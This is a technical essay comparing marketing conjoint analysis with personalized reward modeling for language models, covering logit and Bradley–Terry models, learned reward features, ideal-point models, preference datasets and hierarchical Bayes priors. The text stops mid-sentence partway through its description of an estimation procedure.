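# Learning Individual Reward Models from Few Comparisons: Lessons from Marketing Conjoint Analysis

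## From product surveys to personal reward models

Conjoint analysis is a market research survey method that estimates how much a person values each feature of a product. Respondents usually judge whole products, often a dozen or so, rather than rating features directly, and the analyst infers the value of each feature from those judgements. Green, Krieger and Wind (2001), in *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis*, count thousands of applications, including a study, covering about 50 hotel attributes, that Marriott used to design its Courtyard chain.

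Developers of language models now face an estimation problem of the same form. They want a chatbot to answer each user the way that user prefers, but for any one user they have only a handful of comparisons, in which the user saw two answers and picked one. A reward model learns from such comparisons to give each response to a prompt a score meant to predict human preference. The usual reward model gives a response the same score for every user. To build a personal one, developers have to estimate from very few comparisons how one user differs from the rest. Marketing researchers have been doing this with shoppers since about 1970.

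### A choice-based conjoint survey

The standard format today is choice-based conjoint. *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation* (Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train, 2019) describes it as asking people to choose from hypothetical menus that imitate a market. Many economists distrust surveys of what people say they would choose, particularly for goods that nobody buys or sells, but this format is widely accepted in marketing.

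Orme (2019), in *A Short History of Conjoint Analysis*, gives a typical question. The respondent sees three cars:

- from the Far East, rear-wheel drive, four doors, 16,000 dollars
- from Europe, all-wheel drive, two doors, 20,000 dollars
- from the USA, front-wheel drive, four doors, 18,000 dollars

A fourth option is to buy none of them. The respondent picks one and goes on to the next question, which shows different cars.

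Each car is a profile, meaning one option described by its attributes. The attributes here are origin, drive, doors and price, and each takes one of a few levels. The researcher fixes the attributes and levels before the survey starts, drawing on focus groups, interviews and the company's own knowledge. The researcher also decides which combinations to show. If every car from the Far East were also the cheapest on the screen, the researcher could not tell from any number of answers whether people liked the origin or the price. The researcher therefore chooses combinations in which the attributes vary as independently of one another as possible. The design also has to stay small. The survey platform in *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) allows at most six attributes with two to four levels each, because respondents tire quickly beyond that.

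The analyst estimates part-worths from the choices. A part-worth is the amount that one attribute level adds to one person's utility for an option, so the utility of the first car is the sum of the part-worths of "Far East", "rear-wheel drive", "four doors" and "16,000 dollars". Adding part-worths in the same way predicts the person's liking for cars that were not in the survey. In Orme's account, the method rests on the premise that people can choose sensibly between whole products but cannot reliably report how much they care about each attribute. Each choice gives little information, though, because it shows which car the person preferred but not by how much.

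### From utility to choice probability

The same person, asked the same question twice, will sometimes answer differently. Random utility theory, the framework in which Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999), in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, place the conjoint methods, handles this by splitting the utility of option $j$ into two parts:

$$U_j = V_j + \varepsilon_j$$

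Here $V_j$ is the sum of the part-worths and $\varepsilon_j$ is response error, the part of the answer that stable preferences do not explain. This error can come from inattention, mood, or a feature the researcher left out. The person picks the option with the highest $U_j$.

Turning this into a probability requires an assumption about the errors. The convenient one is that they are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Suppose the error on option $j$ happens to equal $t$. Option $j$ then beats a rival $k$ if $\varepsilon_k$ is below $t + V_j - V_k$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-t}e^{V_k - V_j})$. Multiplying over all rivals, averaging over the possible values of $t$ and substituting $s = e^{-t}$ gives

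$$P(j) = \int_0^\infty \exp\Big(-s\sum_k e^{V_k - V_j}\Big)\,ds = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}$$

where the sum runs over every option, $j$ included. This is the logit model. With only two options, A and B, it shrinks to

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A - V_B)}} = \sigma(V_A - V_B)$$

with $\sigma$ standing for the logistic function. A question with two options is a comparison, and it is the kind of question on which developers train reward models.

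The two-option formula is also the Bradley–Terry model from 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how developers use it. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$. Developers train $r$ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. If $r$ is a weighted sum of features of the text, training is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, the same regression that a conjoint analyst fits to two-option data. The two fields therefore share a statistical model but differ in what the options are, where the features come from and how many answers each person gives.

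### One user, three weights

Suppose, for example, that responses differ only in length (in hundreds of words), warmth (0 for plain, 1 for warm) and citation of sources (0 for no, 1 for yes). A user, Ana, has weights of −0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 for these features, which means she dislikes length, likes warmth and likes sources more. She asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a cold. Response A is 300 words long, plain and cites sources. Response B is 100 words long, warm and cites no sources.

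$$V_A = -0.5 \times 3 + 1.0 \times 0 + 1.5 \times 1 = 0$$

$$V_B = -0.5 \times 1 + 1.0 \times 1 + 1.5 \times 0 = 0.5$$

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.5}} \approx 0.38$$

Ana picks B about 62 times in 100. A second user, Ben, has the same weights except that he gives sources a weight of 2.5. His utilities are 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, so he picks A about 62 times in 100. If a single model learns from equal numbers of their answers to this question, the combined answers split about evenly and it predicts 50 percent, which is wrong for both users. Randomness in each user's choices also limits what personalization can gain here, since even a model that knew Ana's weights perfectly would predict her choice wrongly about 38 times in 100.

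### How the two fields correspond

| Conjoint analysis | Personal reward modeling |
|---|---|
| Profile | Response to a prompt |
| Attribute | Reward feature |
| Part-worth | User weight |
| Respondent | User |
| Pretest sample | Training users |

Reward features are functions of the prompt and response that all users share. One person's reward is a weighted sum of these features, where the user weights measure how much that person cares about each one. A pretest sample is a group of earlier respondents whose answers the researcher uses to form expectations about the next respondent. Training users serve the same purpose for a reward model.

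A part-worth is the value of one level of an attribute, whereas a user weight is multiplied by the amount of a feature. The two are the same for a yes-or-no feature such as citing sources. Ana's weight for length, −0.5 per hundred words, corresponds to what Green and colleagues call the vector model, a variant of conjoint analysis in which preference is calculated by multiplying each attribute's amount by its importance weight and adding the results.

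The correspondence is weakest in the row for attributes. A conjoint researcher lists the attributes before anyone answers. Brauner's platform can also send a profile's levels to a language model, which turns them into a scenario of three to five sentences for respondents to read. Reward modelers start with the finished text and have to infer the levels from it.

The main problem the two fields share is a shortage of answers from each person. In a study of credit cards that Green and colleagues describe, 12 attributes had 35 levels in total, enough for 186,624 different cards. Only differences within an attribute matter, so there were 35 − 12 = 23 part-worths to estimate for each person, who judged only eight cards. The shortage can be far worse for reward models. They compute a score from a numerical summary of the response, which has 4,096 entries in models such as LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B,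 according to Liu and colleagues. Estimating a separate weight for every entry would take thousands of answers from each user. With twenty, countless sets of weights would fit equally well but give different predictions for the next comparison.

There are a few ways to deal with this. The credit card researchers also asked people to rate levels and attributes directly, and used the eight cards to refine those ratings. An analyst can instead use fewer weights per person, or borrow from other people's answers through a population prior, which is a distribution of part-worths across people that serves as the starting belief about someone new.

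### From pooled models to individual ones, twice

Conjoint analysis grew out of mathematical psychology. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey gave axioms under which rankings of combinations can yield numerical measurements of their components. Paul Green saw a use for this in marketing, and in 1971 he and Vithala Rao published the first marketing journal article on it. Respondents in early studies sorted perhaps eighteen cards, and analysts estimated a separate set of part-worths for each person. In 1985 Richard Johnson's company, Sawtooth Software, released Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, a program that chose each person's next question based on their previous answers. Choice-based conjoint came instead from Daniel McFadden's work on the logit model in the early 1970s, which Jordan Louviere and others brought into marketing in the 1980s. Choices felt more natural than ratings but gave so little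 information that, as Orme recounts, analysts usually could not model each respondent and fitted one model to a whole group. In the 1990s hierarchical Bayes made individual models possible again by estimating every person's part-worths and the population prior together. This method and commercial software available from 1993 made choice-based conjoint the leading form of conjoint analysis by the turn of the century.

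Reward modeling started with the pooled model. In the standard procedure, annotators compare responses, and developers fit one reward function to all the comparisons, then tune the language model to produce responses that score well. If Ana and Ben are both annotators, their disagreement enters the fit as noise. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) criticized the assumption that preferences are uniform, but noted that no developer can gather enough data to tune a separate model for every user.

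The way round that obstacle has been to share nearly everything. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a method that learns a set of base reward functions from many people and then estimates only a new user's coefficients on them, with the Bradley–Terry model linking rewards to answers. In tests on simulated users, five answers from a new user were enough to beat a standard reward model. LoRe, another method from 2025, has the same structure, and Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write it compactly:

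$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V w_u$$

The vector $e(x,y)$ is the language model's numerical summary of the prompt and response, with 4,096 entries in the paper's experiments. The matrix $V$, which all users share, condenses this vector into $K$ reward features, and the vector $w_u$ holds user $u$'s weights on them. With $K$ at 8, each new user adds eight unknowns instead of 4,096, which brings the problem back to the size of a conjoint survey. Eldagla and colleagues then split $w_u$ into an average shared by all users and a personal deviation, so they can remove the deviations and measure how much they contribute to accuracy.

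### Who the users are

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from three datasets, and in one of them the users are not people.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (PRISM), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through an online platform for paid research and asked each to hold six conversations with language models. Participants opened each conversation with a message, saw up to four responses from different models, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The best-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two responses at each turn. All participants used English, and the sample leans White, Western and educated. The researchers also told the models to keep answers to 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. This suited their purposes, but it made length,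 in conjoint terms, an attribute with almost a single level. The data therefore have hardly any variation from which to learn a weight on length like Ana's.

PersonalLLM uses simulated users. The researchers took 10,402 prompts, collected eight responses to each from strong language models, and scored every response with ten existing reward models. Each simulated user is a random set of ten weights, and the user's preference for a response is the weighted sum of its ten scores. In one experiment, 10,000 past users each give feedback on 50 prompts and a new user gives feedback on five, each time picking a favorite and least favorite from the eight responses. Simulating users is inexpensive and lets researchers check estimates against known preferences. It is also an easy test for the methods above, because the simulated users follow the weighted-sum model exactly and make no response errors.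 Their weights are also never negative, so a user can be indifferent to what one of the ten models rewards but cannot dislike it.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) released Community Alignment, a dataset built with 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The project also ran a separate survey of 15,000 people. Annotators picked the best of four responses at each turn. Responses drawn independently from a model tend to express similar values, so the researchers had a model write responses that deliberately differed, for much the same reason that a conjoint designer varies the attributes.

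| Dataset | Who answers | Questions per person | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 real people | 19 (median) | Ratings of up to four responses, then of two |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated users | 50 for past users, 5 for new ones | Best and worst of eight responses |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 real people | 67 (median) | Best of four responses |

The two medians come from Zhang and colleagues, who count "comparisons". Their PRISM total of 27,172 equals the number of messages participants sent, so each comparison is one message with all its responses. Counting pairs gives much higher totals, because a choice among four responses yields three pairs, the winner against each loser.

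Eldagla and colleagues fitted their model to real people's choices in PRISM and Community Alignment and found no reliable gain from the personal deviations in users' weights. On Community Alignment, switching the deviations off changed accuracy on choices kept out of the fitting by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The method can detect individual tastes in artificial users with planted preferences, where a user's own weights beat another user's by 40 percentage points. A shortage of answers does not fully explain the result for real people, since Community Alignment users with 250 or more pairs showed no gain either. People's tastes may differ too weakly for the method to detect, or in ways that its features do not capture.

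In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and had each talk blind to several models, including one tuned to that person's own earlier ratings and one tuned to everyone's pooled ratings. People liked both better than an untuned model, but the personal version did only marginally better than the pooled one. The two-year gap may have weakened the personal version if people's tastes had changed. The researchers also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. The simulated participants ranked the models in roughly the right order overall, but they predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own consistency would allow, which is a reason to discount results that rest on simulated users alone.

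## What takes the place of product attributes in text

Reward modelers have no list of attributes to start from. A chatbot's answer has a length, a tone, an order of points and many other properties, and nobody has marked which ones people care about. To build a personal reward model, developers have to describe each response with a short list of numbers that users can value differently. Most methods learn these numbers from many users' comparisons of responses. Another approach has a language model name the properties that the numbers represent.

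### Learning features from everyone's comparisons

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use the structure introduced earlier, in which a shared matrix $V$ condenses a pretrained reward model's summary $e(x,y)$ of prompt and response into $K$ reward features. They make each user's reward a weighted average of those features:

$$R(x,y) = V^\top e(x,y), \qquad r_u(x,y) = w_u\cdot R(x,y), \qquad w_{uk}\ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_{uk}=1$$

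Fitting has two stages. The developer first fits $V$ and every training user's weights together, by minimizing

$$\sum_u \frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\log\Big(1+e^{-w_u\cdot(R(x,y^+)-R(x,y^-))}\Big)$$

Here $y^+$ is the response that user $u$ chose, $y^-$ is the one the user rejected, and $n_u$ is the number of comparisons from that user. The inner term is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded choice. Dividing by $n_u$ keeps users with many comparisons from dominating the fit. When a new user arrives, the developer freezes $V$ and minimizes the same expression over that user's $K$ weights alone. Bose and colleagues try values of $K$ from 2 to 50 and keep the one that best predicts comparisons not used in the fit.

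The model learns its features from the training users' choices, without predefined meanings. If some users consistently choose the shorter answer where others choose the longer one, a feature that tracks length improves the fit. The features therefore capture a mix of what the training users disagreed about and what they all liked.

Because weights cannot be negative, the model cannot give Ana, who dislikes length, her weight of −0.5 on it. To represent her, it needs a feature that rises as answers get shorter. With only one feature, every user has a weight of 1 and there is no personalization. Eldagla and colleagues show the effect on artificial users with opposed tastes. With one feature, LoRe predicted 51 percent of choices correctly, which is chance level, while a model that allowed negative weights predicted 89 percent. LoRe caught up with two features, so it can represent dislikes but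 needs an extra feature to do so.

It is less clear how LoRe's accuracy depends on the number of answers. Bose and colleagues report that accuracy on new users rises steadily with more answers on all three of their datasets. But Eldagla and colleagues, who corresponded with LoRe's developers, found a bug in the released code and say it affected the published accuracies. The code stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the winner from the punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues fixed this, accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, no better than the pretrained reward model.

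In the corrected tests on Community Alignment, more features made LoRe worse. It came within half a percentage point of the pretrained reward model with one feature, but fell about three points below it with five or more. LoRe fitted 99.5 percent of the training comparisons but predicted only 61 percent of the held-out ones, which suggests that the additional features let it memorize the training data.

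### How many users the features need

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) independently proposes the same weighted sum, as does the reward factorization method described earlier. Unlike LoRe, the paper's Reward Feature Model allows negative weights. It also trains the language model that reads the text, whereas LoRe trains only a matrix on top. Fitting a new user is a logistic regression with $K$ unknowns. This problem is convex, so any minimum the fit reaches is the lowest one, regardless of the starting point.

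They also ask how much data it takes for a model to work on people outside the training group. Suppose $m$ training users, drawn at random from the population, each answer $n$ comparisons. Let $L_{\text{train}}$ be a model's average loss on those comparisons and $L_{\text{new}}$ its expected loss on a new comparison from a random person, with losses rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any fixed model, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

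$$|L_{\text{new}}-L_{\text{train}}|\le\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{W}{n}+B\right)}\right],\qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

$W$ measures how much the loss varies across a single user's comparisons, and $B$ measures how much the average loss varies between users. The proof treats each user, rather than each comparison, as one independent draw. A user's average loss over $n$ comparisons has variance $W/n+B$. The proof then applies Bernstein's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws is likely to fall from its expected value.

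More comparisons per person shrink only the part of the error that comes from $W$. Only more people can shrink the part that comes from $B$. Take $W=0.04$, $B=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$ as an illustration, with a budget of 10,000 comparisons:

| Training users | Comparisons each | Largest gap the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

If the 100 users in the first row answered forever, the bound would fall only from 0.043 to 0.042.

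The formula favors one comparison per person, but a developer of personal models cannot follow that because one answer gives almost no information about $K$ weights. Barreto and colleagues address this in the theory by treating the fitting of a person's weights as part of the model, so each person also supplies the answers for that step. This suggests that developers should collect enough answers from each person to fit the weights and spend the rest of the budget on more people. The bound is a worst case. A second bound, for the model that the fit selects, is looser because it grows with the variety of models the developer could have chosen. Both are more useful for comparing data collection plans than for setting a sample size.

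Barreto and colleagues computed 13 properties of each response, such as its length and number of adverbs, and gave each simulated user a like or dislike for every property. They trained the model only on the users' choices, so it had to learn its own features. Accuracy on 500 new users rose with the number of training users. When the model learned 32 or more features, disagreement among users barely reduced its accuracy, even though 13 features would have been enough in principle. Accuracy was about 70 percent after ten answers from a new user. The model adapted well after thirty answers, and further answers helped only slightly. These simulated users never contradict themselves, so real people would probably have to answer more questions.

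In another test, Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the pooled comparisons, without recording who made each choice, and then refitted its last layer to each new user. The refitted models did no better than the original. They conclude that features learned from pooled data do not capture how people differ, but ten answers may also be too few to fit the roughly two thousand weights in the last layer of a model that size. Either explanation is a reason to record who made each comparison, because the model can then learn a small set of features on which people differ.

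### Ideal points

With a weighted sum, more of a feature is always better or always worse. Many tastes do not work that way. Someone may like answers of about 200 words and find both 100 and 300 words worse. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed a model for such cases in 1950, in which each person has an ideal point and prefers whatever lies closer to it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, apply it to reward models. A network $f$ places prompts and responses in a space that all users share, and a user's reward falls with squared distance from the ideal point $a_u$:

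$$r_u(x,y)=-\lVert f(x,y)-f(a_u)\rVert^2,\qquad a_u=\sum_{k=1}^K w_{uk}\,p_k$$

The points $p_1,\dots,p_K$ are prototypes learned from all users. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, as in LoRe, so every user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes. A new user again needs to give only enough answers to fit $K$ weights.

This is closer to a weighted sum than it looks. Let $\ell$ be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and $a$ the user's ideal length. Then

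$$-(\ell-a)^2=-\ell^2+2a\ell-a^2$$

The term $a^2$ is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels. This leaves a user weight of $2a$ on length and a squared-length term that is identical for everyone. An ideal-point model is therefore a weighted sum with an extra shared feature. It lets people differ in which length they like best but not in how strongly they dislike departures from it.

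Chen and colleagues use the same expansion to show how the error for a new user depends on the data. When $f$ is linear, the excess error is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+DK^2}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{t}}$$

where $D$ is the length of the text's numerical summary, $m$ the number of training users and $t$ the number of comparisons each person answers. The second term says that doubling the number of prototypes doubles the answers needed from each new user. The first term agrees with Barreto and colleagues that some of the error yields only to more training users. It is very pessimistic, though. With a summary of 1,000 numbers, it drops below 1 only after a million training users.

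In simulations where users had ideal points, using several prototypes instead of one raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, and about 40 answers from a new user gave nearly the accuracy the model reached on its training users. On summaries of Reddit posts, ten answers gave 91.6 percent accuracy on new users, against 92.8 percent on training users. The Reddit test was easy because the choices came from a rule under which a majority of users preferred the longer summary and a minority the shorter, and the model only had to identify each person's group. The test also used a variant, PAL-B, that replaces distance with a preferred direction for each prompt. As Bose and colleagues point out, this variant is a special case of their own weighted average, so its success is not evidence for ideal points.

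PAL cannot represent a user whose ideal lies outside the region that the prototypes enclose. If the prototypes' ideal lengths are 100 and 300 words, no blend of them reaches 500. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of user appear. They also found that on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images, PAL beat the best earlier model with just one prototype. They suspect this is partly because the annotators were given strict instructions. Annotators who follow a rubric don't report their own preferences, so no method can learn features of personal taste from their choices.

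### Separating common from personal taste

In LoRe and PAL, one set of weights holds both what a user shares with everyone and what is particular to that user. The split that Eldagla and colleagues make between the two, which they call Reward Basis Decomposition, is $w_u=\bar w+\delta_u$, with $\bar w$ common to all users and $\delta_u$ one user's deviation. Weights can have either sign. To keep the deviations from absorbing noise, the fit adds a penalty to the usual loss:

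$$\lambda_{\text{pop}}\lVert V\bar w\rVert^2+\lambda_\delta\,\frac1N\sum_{u=1}^N\lVert V\delta_u\rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of users. A larger $\lambda_\delta$ keeps each user's reward closer to the common reward. The penalty applies to the products $V\bar w$ and $V\delta_u$ because the individual features have no fixed meaning. We can mix them and adjust the weights to match without changing any prediction.

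The number of features hardly mattered on real data. On Community Alignment, the model beat the pretrained reward model by about three percentage points whether it had one feature or twenty. On artificial users whose tastes depended on ten named qualities, accuracy stopped rising at four features.

In the test closest to a conjoint survey, Eldagla and colleagues fitted the model to 140 people, froze $V$ and $\bar w$, and then estimated a deviation for each of 60 new users.

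| Answers from the new user | Accuracy with common weights only | Accuracy with a personal deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Personal weights never improved predictions. With few answers they seem to have made predictions slightly worse, as one would expect if the weights were fitting noise, but the differences at five and ten answers are about as large as their margins of error.

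Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the method could have detected individual preferences from so little data by adding artificial ones to PRISM. They split the users into two groups with opposite preferences along a chosen direction in the embeddings and altered the data to match. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. However, the added signal was strong. It was half the typical distance between two responses, roughly 32 times the difference expected along a single direction if differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. The test therefore shows that 15 pairs are enough to detect a very strong preference, but not whether they are enough to detect one of ordinary strength.

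### Features with names

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) stays much closer to conjoint practice. All users answer the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with three or four possible responses. The method's reward model is called FaRM.

1. GPT-4o reads the whole questionnaire, without seeing anyone's choices, and lists 20 features on which the responses differ, such as humor, brevity and technical detail. It also describes what a low and a high score on each feature would mean.
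2. A smaller language model scores every response from 1 to 5 on every feature. FaRM averages over the model's uncertainty instead of taking its single most likely score. If the model gives probability 0.40 to a score of 3, 0.55 to 4 and 0.05 to 5, the feature's value is 3.65.
3. The developer fits the user's 20 weights to that user's choices with the logit model.

In symbols, with $p_f(s)$ the probability of score $s$ on feature $f$,

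$$\phi_f(x,y)=\sum_{s=1}^5 s\,p_f(s\mid x,y)$$

In the last step, FaRM estimates weights from one person's answers, as conjoint analysts do with choice questions, but it uses scored features instead of designed attributes. It needs no training data from other users because the features come from the responses and the weights come from that person's answers. The weights are also readable, so a developer can tell a user that the assistant has inferred a taste for humor, and the user can object.

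Thonet and colleagues varied the number of questions from about 60 down to 8. FaRM predicted choices better than a conventional reward model trained on the same user's answers with every number of questions tested, and on one of two datasets it kept its accuracy with as few as 16. The conventional model had far more parameters to fit and overfitted badly. On the same dataset, it matched 99.8 percent of the training choices but only 70.9 percent of the test choices, compared with 80.6 and 75.3 percent for FaRM.

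Both datasets used simulated users, who were ten fantasy characters and eight profiles made by combining three either-or preferences, such as child-friendly or expert. GPT-4o wrote the responses, made the choices for these users and named the features, so their preferences almost certainly depended on qualities that GPT-4o could name. Real people may choose for reasons that neither they nor a language model would put into words, and this test could not show whether they do.

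### Products that also resist listing

Marketing researchers have met the same difficulty with products whose appeal is visual. *Form + Function* (Kang, Ren and colleagues, 2019) explains why naming the qualities buyers like is not enough. One large survey asks 250,000 new car buyers a year about styling and 28 aspects of image, including "sleek" and "rugged". Learning that a buyer likes sleek cars doesn't tell a designer what to draw, because people disagree about what is sleek and a sleek sports car looks nothing like a sleek SUV.

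In text, too, a named feature can duplicate another, or stand for something different depending on which model writes the examples. Eldagla and colleagues had language models write pairs of responses that differed in one named quality, and recorded the direction in which each quality moved the reward model's summary. The directions for "safety" and "values" were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. When two different models wrote the pairs, the directions for most qualities roughly agreed, but those for "repetition" were partly opposed (−0.25). FaRM's 20 features could have both problems.

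Kang and colleagues' solution was to make shape adjustable. They described a car's body by geometric measurements, such as hood length and windshield pitch, and drew it in three dimensions from those numbers. Each question had two parts. Respondents first saw two shapes and said which they preferred, and by how much. They then saw the same shapes with prices and fuel economy attached, and said which car they would be more likely to buy. A person's score for a shape with measurements $z$ is

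$$S(z)=\sum_j\alpha_j\big[k(z,z_j^+)-k(z,z_j^-)\big],\qquad k(z,z')=e^{-\gamma\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}$$

where $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are the chosen and rejected shapes in question $j$. The function $k$ is near 1 for similar shapes and near 0 for different ones, so a shape scores well if it resembles those the person chose. This allows for someone who likes both pickups and sports cars but dislikes the sedans in between, which neither a weighted sum of the measurements nor a single ideal point could capture. The score then enters an ordinary conjoint utility as one more attribute:

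$$U=\lambda S(z)+\beta\cdot a$$

where $a$ lists the levels of price and fuel economy and $\beta$ their part-worths. This makes it possible to estimate what a person would pay for a particular shape.

Dew (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Measurement with Unstructured Data*, measures preferences without needing products whose attributes can be adjusted. He sometimes represents clothing by passing photographs through VGG-19, a network built to classify images. It turns each photograph into 4,096 numbers, and principal components analysis reduces these to the few directions along which the photographs vary most. Dew then models a respondent's utility as a smooth function of position in that space, assuming that similar items have similar utilities. One set of studies instead used numerical summaries from a clothing company's recommendation system and collected 40 ratings per person. Predicted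 and actual ratings of new items correlated at 0.35, compared with 0.17 for a simple rule that copied the person's rating of the most similar item. Some of that gain may come from the choice of items, because Dew's method selected which items to show, while the simple rule learned from random ones.

Dew's procedure keeps principal components, which preserve the ways in which products differ whether or not anyone cares about them, while LoRe keeps the directions that explain past choices. Dew's procedure can therefore capture a new respondent's preference for something no earlier respondent cared about, but some of its directions describe differences, such as lighting or pose, that matter to nobody. After the survey, it also recovers how much a person values a recognizable attribute, even one the researcher had not thought of beforehand. Some evidence suggests that summaries of this kind hold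 information that lists of attributes miss. Compiani, Morozov and Seiler (2025) found that a demand model built on product text and images predicted people's second choices better than a model built on listed attributes.

### What developers gain and lose

With learned features, developers don't have to guess what matters in a response. The features apply to any text, including text that no researcher designed. But they miss qualities that the training users overlooked.

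Suppose that all training users give citing sources the same weight, 1.5, and differ only over length and warmth. A new user, Ben, gives it a weight of 2.5. LoRe can fit the training comparisons without separating sources from the rest of the reward, so each feature is likely to include sources at 1.5, and every weighted average of those features will too. The model predicts that Ben will pick the sourced answer about ibuprofen 38 times in 100, but he picks it 62 times. However many comparisons Ben answers, the model cannot correct his weight on sources. Allowing negative weights on the features would help, because a model with at least three features could then subtract one reward from another and isolate what the training users had in common. Even this would fail if no training user had cared about sources, because their choices would then contain no information about sources.

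A conjoint survey has the opposite weakness, in that it cannot measure a part-worth for an attribute the researcher left out. If the researcher included sources, the survey can measure Ben's part-worth for them even if every earlier respondent agreed about them.

Conjoint researchers also benefit greatly from controlling what varies. In ordinary responses, qualities often occur together. Answers that cite sources, for example, tend to be long, so a user who keeps choosing them might value either the sources or the length. A conjoint design separates the two by including short answers with sources and long answers without them. Language models make this feasible for text because they can rewrite a response to be shorter or warmer, but a developer would need to check that the rewriting changed only the intended quality. The overlap between "safety" and "values" suggests that rewriting will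 often change other qualities too.

Developers can combine hand-made and learned features. Barreto and colleagues note that their model can take hand-made features, such as safety or factuality, alongside the learned ones, and Kang and colleagues' utility already combines a learned score for shape with an explicit term for price. For text, the hand-made features would be the few qualities that developers can name, vary on purpose and explain to users, and the learned features would cover the rest. Each hand-made feature adds a weight to estimate from every new user's answers, so there would have to be few of them.

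## Population priors: estimating one person with the help of others

After choosing the features, a developer has to estimate a new user's weights from a handful of comparisons. Conjoint analysts solve the equivalent problem with hierarchical Bayes, which treats each respondent as a draw from a population. Reward modelers also use other people's answers to stabilize the estimate for one person, but they rarely describe this as using a population prior.

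### Why one person's answers are not enough

Ben, who gives sources a weight of 2.5, compares five pairs of responses that differ only in whether they cite sources. He picks the sourced response all five times, which someone with his weight would do about two times in three. An analyst who knows only these answers has to estimate Ben's weight, $\beta$. The logit model gives the five answers a probability of $\sigma(\beta)^5$, which is 0.21 at $\beta=1$, 0.78 at $\beta=3$ and 0.9998 at $\beta=10$. Maximum likelihood picks the value that makes the answers most probable, but a larger weight always makes them more probable, so the estimate grows without limit. The fitted model then predicts that Ben will choose any response with sources over any response without them, however long or cold it is.

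The same thing happens with several features whenever some set of weights explains every answer. Such a set almost always exists if a user has given no more answers than there are weights. Estimates from ratings fail less dramatically, but Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser point out that when a person rates few profiles relative to the number of part-worths, small changes in the ratings can change the least-squares estimates a lot.

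Pooling everyone's answers cures the instability but describes only an average person. Hierarchical Bayes falls between the two.

### The model

The model has three levels. For person $i$, with $x_j$ listing the attributes of option $j$,

$$P(i \text{ picks } j)=\frac{e^{x_j\cdot\beta_i}}{\sum_k e^{x_k\cdot\beta_i}},\qquad \beta_i\sim N(\mu,\Sigma),\qquad \mu\sim N(m,\Omega),\quad \Sigma\sim \text{IW}(\nu,\Psi)$$

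The first level is the logit model with person $i$'s own part-worths $\beta_i$. The second is the population prior. Its mean $\mu$ is the vector of average part-worths, and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each part-worth varies across people and which part-worths rise and fall together. The third level describes the analyst's uncertainty about $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. IW is the inverse Wishart distribution, a standard choice for an unknown covariance matrix. Its parameter $\Psi$ sets the size and shape of the most likely matrices, and $\nu$ sets how tightly the distribution concentrates around them. Analysts usually make the third level vague so that the estimates depend mostly on the data. *Computing Nash equilibria for product design* (2025) uses this three-level model to work out how competing firms should design their products.

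By Bayes' theorem, the probability of any set of values, given everyone's answers, is proportional to

$$p(\mu)\,p(\Sigma)\prod_i\Big[N(\beta_i\mid\mu,\Sigma)\prod_t P(y_{it}\mid\beta_i)\Big]$$

where $y_{it}$ is person $i$'s choice in question $t$. This distribution has no simple formula for its averages, so analysts draw samples from it with a computer.

### The estimation loop

The program starts from rough guesses for everything and then repeats three steps.

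1. It draws a new $\mu$, treating everyone's current part-worths as known. The draw comes from a normal distribution centered close to the average of the $\beta_i$, and the more people there are, the narrower this distribution is.
2. It draws a new $\Sigma$ in the same way, from an inverse Wishart distribution that reflects how widely the $\beta_i$ currently spread around $\mu$.
3. For each person, it proposes a small random change from $\beta_i$ to $\beta_i'$ and calculates
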